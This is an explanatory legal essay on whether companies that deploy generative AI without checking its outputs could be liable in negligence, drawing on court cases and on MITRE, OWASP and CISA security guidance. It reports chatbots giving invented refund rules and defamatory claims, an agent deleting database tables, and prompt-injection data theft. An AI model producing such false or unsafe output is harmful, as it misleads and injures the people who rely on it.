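# Could failing to check model outputs become legal negligence for AI deployers?

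## Negligence, deployers and what checking an output means

Negligence is the part of civil law that requires people to compensate those they harm through carelessness. It is the usual basis for claims over car crashes and botched surgery, and lawyers now apply it to companies that use generative AI, software that writes text, code or commands in answer to a request. These companies often pass on the output before any person or program has checked it. If wrong or dangerous output harms someone, could a court find the company negligent for not checking it?

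The question has become practical because companies use these models widely and check them unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey in which 47 percent of respondents said that their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were scaling AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own), up from 27 percent a year earlier. The figures on checking are a year older. In IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*, 27 percent of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed everything it produced before use, and about as many said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. In the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*,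 66 percent of workers said they rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 percent said they make mistakes at work because of AI. All of these figures come from questionnaires, not from counts of the outputs themselves.

Legislatures have left much of the resulting harm to older law. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute under which a victim can sue, so claimants turn to the common law. Och (2026) explains in *Negligence & AI* that negligence attracts them because it is flexible and almost any court will hear it. For England and Wales, the fullest account is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The Taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind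 it, points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that judges have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. He adds that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts.

### Developers, deployers and users

A developer is a company that trains a model or makes it available to others. A deployer puts a model to use in its own product, service or work. A user is the person who works with the deployed system, such as a customer typing into a chat window or an employee asking for a draft.

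Google both develops and deploys the models that write AI Overviews, the summaries in its search engine. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google had not corrected them even after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). Google argued in part that users can check the summaries for themselves. The court rejected this defence and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", words that Schneier and Sanders (2026) quote with approval in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* The publishers were harmed without having used the feature, and a deployer can harm such outsiders as easily as its own customers.

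Many deployers do not train the models they use. For example, a software vendor may build a support tool on another company's model and sell it to an airline. The vendor is a deployer because it uses the model in its own product, and the airline is a deployer too. The Taskforce calls the vendor an "application developer" and thinks negligence claims are more likely to succeed against vendors and the firms that install their tools than against the maker of a general-purpose model. According to the summary in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce reasons that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that its maker could have foreseen the harmful one.

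### Two kinds of checking

In conventional software, a programmer fixes the response to each input beforehand. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this to a vending machine, where a coin and a button yield a drink. A machine-learning system, such as a spam filter, instead learns its rules from examples, and neither developer nor deployer settles its behaviour completely in advance. Tests before launch therefore cover only a sample of what the system will produce. Output checking is a further precaution, which includes any step that tests what a model produced before someone or something acts on it. It covers two rather different jobs.

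Output validation tests an output against a format, security, content or privacy policy before other software receives it or a user sees it. For example, it can check whether a reply contains a script that the customer's browser would run, or another customer's address. MITRE, a US non-profit, lists weak validation of this sort as CWE-1426 in its public catalogue of software weaknesses.

Content verification tests whether what the model says is true, or sound enough to rely on. An invented refund rule can pass every validation test, because it is well formed and polite and contains neither code nor personal data. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* points out that a made-up policy looks exactly like a real one when it reaches the customer through the company's own support channel. Conversely, an accurate account of a stranger's travel plans would pass verification, but no company should release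 it. A deployer may therefore validate outputs thoroughly without verifying them at all, and a claimant has to identify which missing check caused the damage.

Companies use several methods, alone or together:

- Format checks reject any output that does not fit a fixed pattern, such as a valid booking reference.
- Guardrails are software outside the model that screens its inputs or outputs and blocks, changes or flags them.
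- Comparison with a source document tests whether a text that the company trusts, such as its own policy page, supports the answer.
- Sampling of logs means that staff read a share of past conversations and look for errors.
- Human review before release means that a person approves an output before it leaves the company.

Format checks validate an output, comparison with a source verifies it, and a human reviewer can do both. Sampling usually finds a mistake after a customer has had the chance to act on it, so it mainly protects later customers. Human review catches the most mistakes in principle, but it is also the most expensive check, so companies ration it. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the companies that gain most from AI are more likely to have a settled rule on when outputs need human validation.

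### The elements of negligence

A negligence claimant must prove each element of the claim as more likely than not. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, lists the usual American elements as duty, breach, factual cause, proximate (or legal) cause, and injury. The elements in English law are much the same. A small case about a chatbot shows what each element means in practice.

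In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. Its answer was that a traveller could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price flights. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which excluded claims made after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

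A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people in a given way. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer this duty because of their ordinary relationship as company and consumer. Breach is conduct below the standard of care, the amount of care the duty requires in the circumstances. Courts measure this standard objectively. Choi gives the example of a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver, whom a court would hold to the same standard on the road. The tribunal held that Air Canada breached its duty because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and customers had no reason to double-check one part of its website against another.

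Causation in fact means that the harm would not have happened without the careless act. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Legal cause excludes harm that is too remote from the careless act, or of a kind that nobody could have foreseen. This was not an issue in the case, and the tribunal looked instead at whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, an extra requirement in claims over false statements. The last element is damage, meaning an actual loss, which the tribunal put at 650.88 Canadian dollars.

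The decision is weak authority on checking. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may not have run on a generative model. The tribunal never named a check that the airline should have carried out. It inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer in a sentence or two, in a case where the claimant had no lawyer and the airline offered hardly any evidence. A court that heard testimony about testing and error rates would have to decide what reasonable care requires.

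Three related kinds of liability can arise from the same event. Contract liability depends on what the company promised, not on how careful it was. A chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto offered to buy back a customer's car for the balance of his loan. A sales representative then withdrew the offer and proposed $20,000 instead, more than $7,000 less, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. The dealer honoured the original offer after press attention and now leaves such deals to humans, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026). If the customer had sued, the dispute would probably have been over whether the chatbot could commit the dealer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* analyses such cases using apparent authority, the rule that holds a firm to deals made by someone it allowed to appear to act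 for it. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects contract to settle most claims within the AI supply chain, and negligence to matter mainly where there is no contract.

Strict liability needs no proof of carelessness. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had credited its two managing directors with specialist titles that they did not hold. The court applied unfair competition law, and Eckert (2026) notes in *Liability for AI* that the clinic was liable for the false statements even if it had programmed the chatbot correctly. In a negligence claim, correct programming would have been the clinic's main defence. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the false statements but not to pay damages, and the clinic may still appeal.

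Regulatory fines also differ from negligence damages because a regulator can punish a breach that hurt nobody. In Choi's example, a driver runs a red light without hitting anyone. The police may issue a ticket, but no one has a negligence claim. Similarly, a deployer that checks no outputs owes no negligence damages if no one is harmed.

### The argument in six premises

The case for calling an unchecked output negligent has six premises, and the claimant needs all of them:

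1. The deployer owed a duty of care to the person harmed.
2. The harm was foreseeable, because the weakness behind it is publicly recognised.
3. Published guidance names a precaution against that weakness.
4. The precaution was worth its cost.
5. Leaving it out caused the harm.
6. The loss is of a kind that the law compensates.

Premises 2 to 4 together make the argument for breach, and they are where a case about checking outputs differs most from a case about a wet floor. Claimants can cite widely recognised categories of AI risk, such as invented facts and overreliance, as evidence that the general type of harm was foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the particular answer. Och expects defendants to reply that no settled standard existed at the time and that the claimant is judging with hindsight. That reply can defeat premise 3 without defeating premise 2, since a danger may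 be well known while nobody agrees on how to guard against it. Premise 4 depends on weighing the cost of checking against the expected harm, a test American lawyers call the Hand formula.

Premises 3 and 4 are not strictly necessary. The tribunal in Moffatt's case relied on neither, and another court might also infer carelessness from a plainly wrong answer. But a deployer with a lawyer will ask what it should have done differently, and a claimant who can name a published, affordable precaution has a much better reply than one who can only point to the error.

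The Taskforce partly supports the same conclusion. As A&O Shearman summarise its view, a professional who exercises no oversight over an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent. It also thinks developers and deployers are highly likely to be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much then depends on the supervision "that is exercised or should have been exercised", a phrase quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The Taskforce says less about how much supervision a company should exercise over an ordinary customer chatbot than about whose statement the chatbot's answer is. It thinks a court will probably treat the answer as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. That would make the company the right defendant,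 but it would not prove that the company was careless.

### A travel company's assistant

Suppose a travel company runs a support assistant on its website. It licenses the model from a developer, so it is only a deployer. The assistant states the refund rules when customers ask, and it can change bookings by sending commands to the reservation system. The company tested the assistant before launch, but since then it has let the assistant's replies and commands go out unchecked.

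A customer asks the assistant about a bereavement discount and gets the answer that she can claim it after the trip, but the company requires her to claim it before. She pays $800 for a ticket that should have cost her $400, and the company refuses to refund the difference. The missing step is content verification, which at its simplest means comparing the answer with the company's own refund page.

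On another day a customer asks the assistant to cancel his flight. The model writes a command with the wrong booking reference, and the reservation system cancels a stranger's seat. The stranger pays $900 at the airport for a replacement. He has no contract with the travel company, because his employer bought the original ticket. Output validation could have stopped the command by testing whether the booking belonged to the logged-in customer. A format check would have let it through, because the reference was valid.

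The customer with the $800 ticket can establish a duty more easily, since her position is like Moffatt's, but she will face argument over how reliably any software can verify free text and at what price. The stranger can point to a precaution that takes only a few lines of code, but he will have more difficulty with duty (premise 1), because he never dealt with the assistant and has no contract to rely on. Both have lost only money, which courts are often slow to compensate in negligence. If the mistaken command had instead deleted a passenger's request for a wheelchair, and the passenger had fallen on the aircraft steps, the loss would be a bodily injury, for which courts award damages most readily.

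## Whom a deployer owes care, and for which losses

The customer with the $800 ticket and the stranger who lost his seat must each show that the travel company owed them care before a court will consider what the company failed to check. This is difficult because they lost only money, and neither the United States nor England has a general duty to protect other people's finances. A company whose conduct creates a risk of bodily injury or property damage, however, ordinarily owes care to the people it endangers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, states roughly this rule, and English judges reach much the same result through long-settled categories of relationship, such as that between drivers and other road users.

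Under the economic loss rule, a claimant generally cannot recover in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The English Court of Appeal awarded damages for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not for the further melts that the factory could have sold during the power cut. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a leak forced residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood and local businesses lost customers. The businesses could not claim in negligence because the gas had not damaged their property. Judges worry that one careless act could otherwise lead to claims without limit, and a chatbot could create this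 problem by giving thousands of people the same wrong answer.

English judges have had little chance to apply these rules to AI, so lawyers pay close attention to the legal statement the Taskforce published on 7 July 2026 after a public consultation. The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects them to find it persuasive. The statement's main conclusion is that judges can use ordinary negligence law to decide claims over AI failures, in many cases without practical difficulty. The Taskforce expects courts to extend existing duties by analogy, a step at a time.

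An employer is liable for the wrongs of its employees even if it did nothing wrong itself, but an AI system is not a person, so a company cannot be liable on that basis for what its chatbot does. According to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce suggests that a court should instead examine the careless acts that permitted a false output, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment. On that view, the travel company's negligent act, if there was one, was launching the assistant with nothing in place to compare its answers with the refund page, and the invented refund rule is only evidence of that act.

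### A customer told a false rule

Courts in both countries make an exception to the economic loss rule for negligent misstatement, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied. In England the exception dates from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency relied on a favourable answer from a client's bank about whether the client could pay its bills, and lost about £17,000 when the client collapsed. The House of Lords, then the highest English court, accepted that a person who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on it. The agency's claim still failed because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

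Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was of this type, which is why the Civil Resolution Tribunal could compensate a purely financial loss. The tribunal took its list of requirements from *Queen v. Cognos* (1993), a Supreme Court of Canada case in which an interviewer had misled a job applicant. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity when it was just part of the airline's website. The airline also relied on its tariff, the published conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal the relevant pages. If it had, much of the argument might have been about contract. The tribunal's rulings do not bind courts.

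In England the duty is close to established, at least where the company presents the chatbot as speaking for it. A disclaimer could weaken the claim, as it did in *Hedley Byrne*. A&O Shearman report the Taskforce's view that a provider is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and disclaims any review. The provider may still imply something about how carefully it developed and tested the tool. Consumers have some protection against disclaimers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990) the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, and a judge could take the same view of a disclaimer under a chat window.

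An English customer who then buys from the company may not have to prove carelessness. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement led someone to contract with it is liable unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The travel company would have to show why it was reasonable to believe an answer that no employee had read and no software had checked against the refund page.

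In the United States the duty is arguable and varies by state. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* recognises liability for false information that a business supplies "for the guidance of others in their business transactions". That wording fits an investor reading an audit report better than a family booking flights. Illinois limits this liability to defendants in the business of supplying information, which probably excludes a retailer whose chatbot answers questions as a sideline. Passengers who sue airlines must also contend with the federal Airline Deregulation Act, which overrides most state-law claims about fares. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) the Supreme Court let passengers enforce the airline's own promises but not a state consumer protection statute. An American in Moffatt's position would probably have to claim that the airline broke a promise.

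### A user whom the output injures

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it, his mental health declined, and in February 2024 he took his own life moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of her claims go ahead in May 2025, including negligence.

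The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty. In Florida, people are ordinarily not liable for another person's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does with a patient, and Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. The court instead relied on *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a case about a man whose trenching machine struck a buried electric cable, in which the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" must take reasonable care to lessen it. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, and the court held that they created a foreseeable risk by releasing it to the public and were in a position to control that risk.

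That reasoning reaches well beyond companion apps. A deployer that knows its cooking assistant sometimes suggests poisonous ingredients, and that controls whether the suggestion reaches the user, is in a similar position. But *Garcia* is an early ruling, and the court had to assume that the complaint was true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary by the law professor Goldman, raises the possibility that such interim wins give claimants false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). According to the Associated Press (2026), the court papers did not disclose the terms, and the companies also agreed to settle suits from families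 in Colorado, New York and Texas.

Garcia also sued in product liability, and the court allowed those claims only so far as they arose from the app's design, not from the ideas its characters expressed. She alleged that one design fault was that users could not exclude indecent content. A filter for such content is a form of output validation, so a claimant can argue that its absence is a product defect without challenging any particular sentence.

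For bodily injury, an American deployer's duty of care is established in principle, and arguable where the user did the harm after reading the model's words. English courts would probably agree. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist, who owes the patient care with or without AI. The firm that built the scan-reading tool may owe it too, if it should have known that errors were likely to exist, harm patients and go unnoticed by a radiologist. Because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe, the Taskforce thinks the hospital could be liable for a fault in a supplier's tool even after taking every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the supplier.

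Claims for mental injury alone are harder to win. English law compensates a recognised psychiatric illness but not ordinary distress, and Florida generally refuses damages for negligently caused distress without physical impact on the claimant. The court dismissed only Garcia's own claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because she was not present when the chatbot exchanged messages with her son.

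### A stranger defamed

A separate duty of care to a defamed stranger is doubtful in both countries, because defamation has its own rules about fault and judges rarely let a claimant avoid them by suing in negligence. English law makes an exception for some close relationships. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords let a man sue his former employer in negligence over a careless reference. Most strangers have no such relationship with a deployer, so they would sue in defamation.

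Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google over 22 outputs that its AI tools allegedly produced between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Google moved to dismiss, arguing that he had not identified who received the statements, had not alleged facts showing "actual malice" and had not alleged damage in the way that Tennessee, his home state, requires. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court rejected all three arguments in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). She did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the motion that it can.

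Part of Starbuck's evidence was an estimate generated by Google's own AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was calling the system unreliable while asking the court to rely on its figure. Adams answered that Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible at this stage, and that it was at least possible the figure was right.

The argument over malice matters more to deployers. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The US Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to investigate before publishing is not by itself reckless, so a claimant in Starbuck's position cannot win merely by showing that nobody checked. His case survived mainly because Google had notice. He had complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and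 his letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. He still has to prove that the people responsible at Google had the necessary state of mind. Adams left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later, and distinguished *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won, because the judge there had evidence about the warnings users saw.

A private person needs to prove less. The Tennessee courts allow a defamation claim for "negligence in failing to ascertain the truth of the statement", so the legal test comes very close to whether the defendant checked the content. In England a defamation claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and the dispute is likely to be over who published the words. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce would ask whether the defendant "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company is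 likely to meet that test if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business, or if it reviews the output first.

The Regional Court in Munich relied even less on carelessness when it ruled against Google over its AI Overviews on 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26). Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law has long been lenient to search engines, holding a company that merely lists other people's pages liable only after someone notifies it of a manifest infringement. The court held that Google had made the text of its AI Overviews its own, because they rearrange their sources into a new account and make assertions that appear nowhere in the cited pages. It saw no reason to extend this leniency to the summaries, since people can navigate the internet well without them.

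Once a court treats the text as the company's own statement, the claimant doesn't have to show which check was missing. But the Munich order was only an interim injunction. German courts can order a company to stop an unlawful statement without proof of fault, while damages generally require intent or negligence. Vetrugno mentions no appeal by Google, but reports that the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice in the cosmetic surgery clinic case, which will also raise the question of who is responsible for a chatbot's words.

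### A third party whose system an agent damages

If an agent's faulty command wrecks a machine or injures a passer-by, the ordinary duty for physical harm applies. Whether a deployer also owes a duty for lost data is arguable in both the US and England. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), an insurance dispute, a US federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view of an electronic database in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). Neither case was about negligence, but a deployer's lawyers would cite them to argue that a company whose files an agent deleted has suffered only economic loss.

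It is doubtful that a deployer owes a duty to an outsider who lost only money, like the stranger who paid $900 for a new seat. He did not rely on anything the assistant wrote, so the exception for negligent misstatement does not help him. He might have a claim in California, where the Supreme Court in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979) let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose slow renovation work had kept customers away. The two had no contract, but the court allowed the claim because the work was meant to affect that restaurant in particular. The stranger could argue that the travel company had connected its assistant to the system that held his booking. English courts have been less willing to make such exceptions.

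The outsider's position is even weaker if the agent did damage because someone else misused it. The Taskforce accepts that a company might owe a duty for having created a "source of danger", but expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman are not sure the courts will be so cautious. They cite *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty after selling a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably go to a yard in Bangladesh with dangerous working practices.

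Even a clear lapse may leave nobody with a legal claim. Suppose a company lets an agent send messages to outside websites without checking them. The agent submits a false tip about an unsolved murder to a city's police site, and the police mark it as spam. A court might well find the company careless, but the tip has injured nobody. At most, the city has lost some staff time, and American courts usually refuse to make a careless party repay the cost of public services. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), for example, a city could not recover what it had spent on an evacuation after a train derailed. If officers arrested someone because of the tip, that person would have an injury on which to base a claim.

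### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) is one of two American defences that could defeat a claim even where the deployer owes a duty. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it can block negligence claims as well as defamation claims. In *Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025), the Delaware Superior Court, which later heard Starbuck's case, dismissed claims against Snap, Verizon and Apple over material that had reached a child, all of it created by another user. Goldman notes in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* that the court applied the statute to every theory the claimant had tried, from failure to warn to design defect.

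A deployer whose model writes the harmful text is in a different position, because Section 230 covers only information from someone else. The statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, and the *Garcia* ruling does not mention it. The defence should still protect a deployer whose assistant simply displays another person's review, but it is less clear whether it applies when a model summarises that review and gets it slightly wrong.

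In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. It drew on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she asked whether a person makes any expressive choice after handing a decision to an AI tool. The court was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. In its summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE criticises this analysis as cursory. It also notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling at once. The case settled before any appeal court decided the point.

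If a higher court holds that model output is speech, claims over fiction, opinion and companionship would be weakened most. Defamation law already accounts for the First Amendment through the actual malice rule. The customer's claim over the $800 ticket would be at little risk, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, which clearly includes a false statement about a company's own refund terms.

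## What weakness catalogues and secure-by-design guidance say about model output

A claimant who can show that the travel company owed her a duty of care must next prove breach. To support premises 2 and 3, her lawyer would look for published documents that describe the weakness in the assistant and recommend a precaution against it. Public agencies and non-profits have written many such documents since 2023. None binds a court, although a judge or jury may treat them as evidence of reasonable care. The people who wrote them mostly work in computer security, so they focus on output that attacks other software, leaks data or triggers an unauthorised action, and give much less attention to answers that are merely false.

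### CWE-1426

MITRE's catalogue numbers common types of software and hardware mistakes so that programmers, testers and vendors can use the same name for the same problem. In version 4.15, released on 16 July 2024, MITRE added CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output". A product has this weakness if it uses a generative model whose outputs nobody can directly control and does not check those outputs well enough "to ensure that they align with the intended security, content, or privacy policy".

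The definition places the weakness in the product around the model, so it concerns the deployer that built the product, not the model's developer. MITRE wrote *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, an April 2026 selection of catalogue entries, partly for programmers who use or adopt AI and partly for customers who want to hold those programmers to "minimum expectations for secure code", a phrase that a claimant's lawyer would quote.

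GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a copy of the entry in a public vulnerability database, lists four mitigations:

- Run the model in a space where it has no special privileges, because nobody can trust its output.
- Use "semantic comparators", software that recognises when two differently worded items mean much the same.
- Put a supervisor or guardrail outside the model to monitor and moderate its output.
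- Train the model on a suitable variety of good and bad examples.

Restricting privileges limits the damage from a bad output but does not check the output, and training is mainly the developer's job. So the checks a deployer could be careless to omit are comparators and guardrails. A comparator could in principle test the assistant's answers against the refund page, but MITRE does not specify what to compare an output with, how often, or what should happen when the two disagree.

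A defendant's lawyer could find much to use in the notes and labels on MITRE's entry on model output. Members of MITRE's AI working group drafted the entry in June and July 2024, and it was published quickly "for purposes of timeliness", with additions to follow. Its status is still "Incomplete", and MITRE's notes describe AI as "not well understood from a weakness perspective". The entry is also labelled "Discouraged", meaning that analysts should avoid using it to classify real vulnerabilities, because its definition may change and many such flaws already have a more exact name. The related entry on prompt injection (CWE-1427), an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, is labelled "Allowed" in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

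The claimant can fairly reply that the label concerns how to file vulnerability reports, and that MITRE never suggests that leaving output unchecked is acceptable.

Vendors have used the entry anyway, but by July 2026 GCVE listed only three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426. Microsoft used it in November 2025 for a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the editor Visual Studio Code that let an attacker bypass a security feature. Mattermost, which makes workplace chat software, used it twice. Its AI plugin did not restrict which internet domains the model could contact, so a user could steal data through prompt injection. Its other flaw let users find out when others had read a channel. That looks like an ordinary access control failure, so its listing under CWE-1426 seems to be the kind of misfiling that MITRE wanted to prevent. Microsoft rated its flaw 5 out of 10 for severity, and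 Mattermost rated each of its own 3. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had seen no exploitation of any of them when it reviewed the records.

The word "intended" in the definition is a more serious problem, because it makes the company's own policy the benchmark. If the travel company has a rule that the assistant may state only the refund terms on its published page, an invented refund term breaks the rule, and the missing check falls within CWE-1426. If the company never wrote a content policy, there is nothing to compare the answer with, so it has a better defence than a more careful company that wrote one. A court would probably avoid that result by asking what policy a reasonable travel company would have adopted, but the claimant would then need some other document to show what that policy would have been.

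Both sides should also check which version they quote. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announces CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, with a parallel version 4.21 for users of the old file format. Much of the update changes how the catalogue stores information, but MITRE counts major changes to 1,179 of the 1,477 entries. A court should be interested in the text that was public when the harm occurred.

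### OWASP's lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has published ranked lists of web security risks since 2003. In 2023 it started a separate list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text. The fifth entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of a model's outputs before other components receive them.

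OWASP's advice is more concrete than MITRE's. Builders should treat the model "as any other user", so the reservation system should validate a command from the assistant just as it would one from a stranger. They should encode output for the place where it will appear and use parameterised database queries, which prevent text from acting as a command. They should also log outputs and watch for unusual patterns. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat tool to delete every table in a database, and the tool does so because nothing checks the query the model wrote. OWASP's recommended steps suit a courtroom well because an expert witness can examine a product and report whether its builders took them.

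OWASP separates insecure output handling from overreliance, its term for trusting a model's content too much. *Insecure output handling*, from the Isle of Man government's Cyber Security Centre, makes the same distinction. False content has its own OWASP entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, which uses Air Canada's chatbot as an example. This helps a claimant show that the harm was foreseeable. The definition of overreliance helps the claimant less, because it describes users trusting an answer and "failing to verify its accuracy", so a defendant can say that the customer should have checked. OWASP also recommends that companies automatically validate key outputs, especially in high-stakes settings, and have people fact-check critical or sensitive information, though a question about a fare discount may be neither critical nor sensitive.

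OWASP replaced the 2025 edition in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, misinformation now includes incorrect or unsupported output credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. OWASP's recommended mitigations include grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. This is the closest OWASP comes in these lists to advising the travel company to use its own refund page.

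The new edition also rests on better evidence. OWASP based its earlier rankings on expert opinion, but for 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account, explains that the experts' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The two differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom in the experts' vote but near the top in the incident data, and which rose from ninth to seventh in the final ranking. A claimant could use this as evidence that false output often caused problems and that the industry underrated it.

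OWASP moved Improper Output Handling from fifth to tenth, the largest drop of any entry, and a defendant might argue that experts no longer consider it important. Invicti attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent while this one stayed as serious as before. OWASP also widened the entry to cover programs that automatically fetch images or links named in a model's answer, since an attacker can use them to steal data.

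The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), released in December 2025, gives agents their own list of risks and links each one to incidents that have already happened. Two of the risks bear on output checking. One is unexpected code execution, where agents generate or run unsafe code or commands "without proper isolation or review" (TechRepublic, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*). The other is over-trust, where an agent's confident explanation misleads a human operator into approving something harmful. Over-trust matters to a deployer whose defence is that an employee approved every action, because OWASP has publicly warned that such approval can fail. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced that it had also taken on the Agent Control Standard, which extends this advice towards controls that software enforces while an agent is running.

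### Government guidance in the United States

CISA's main paper on secure by design, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), asks software manufacturers to take ownership of their customers' security. The revised edition of October 2023 applies the same principles to makers of AI systems and models but has no specific line on checking a model's output. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), which CISA wrote with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, comes closer. It mainly addresses companies, such as the travel company, that build AI systems on models they host or reach through another firm's interface. It asks them to measure the outputs of their model and system so that they can "observe sudden and gradual changes in behaviour affecting security". Most false refund rules don't affect security, so this request doesn't cover them. If the system can trigger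 actions, the document also asks companies to restrict which actions are possible.

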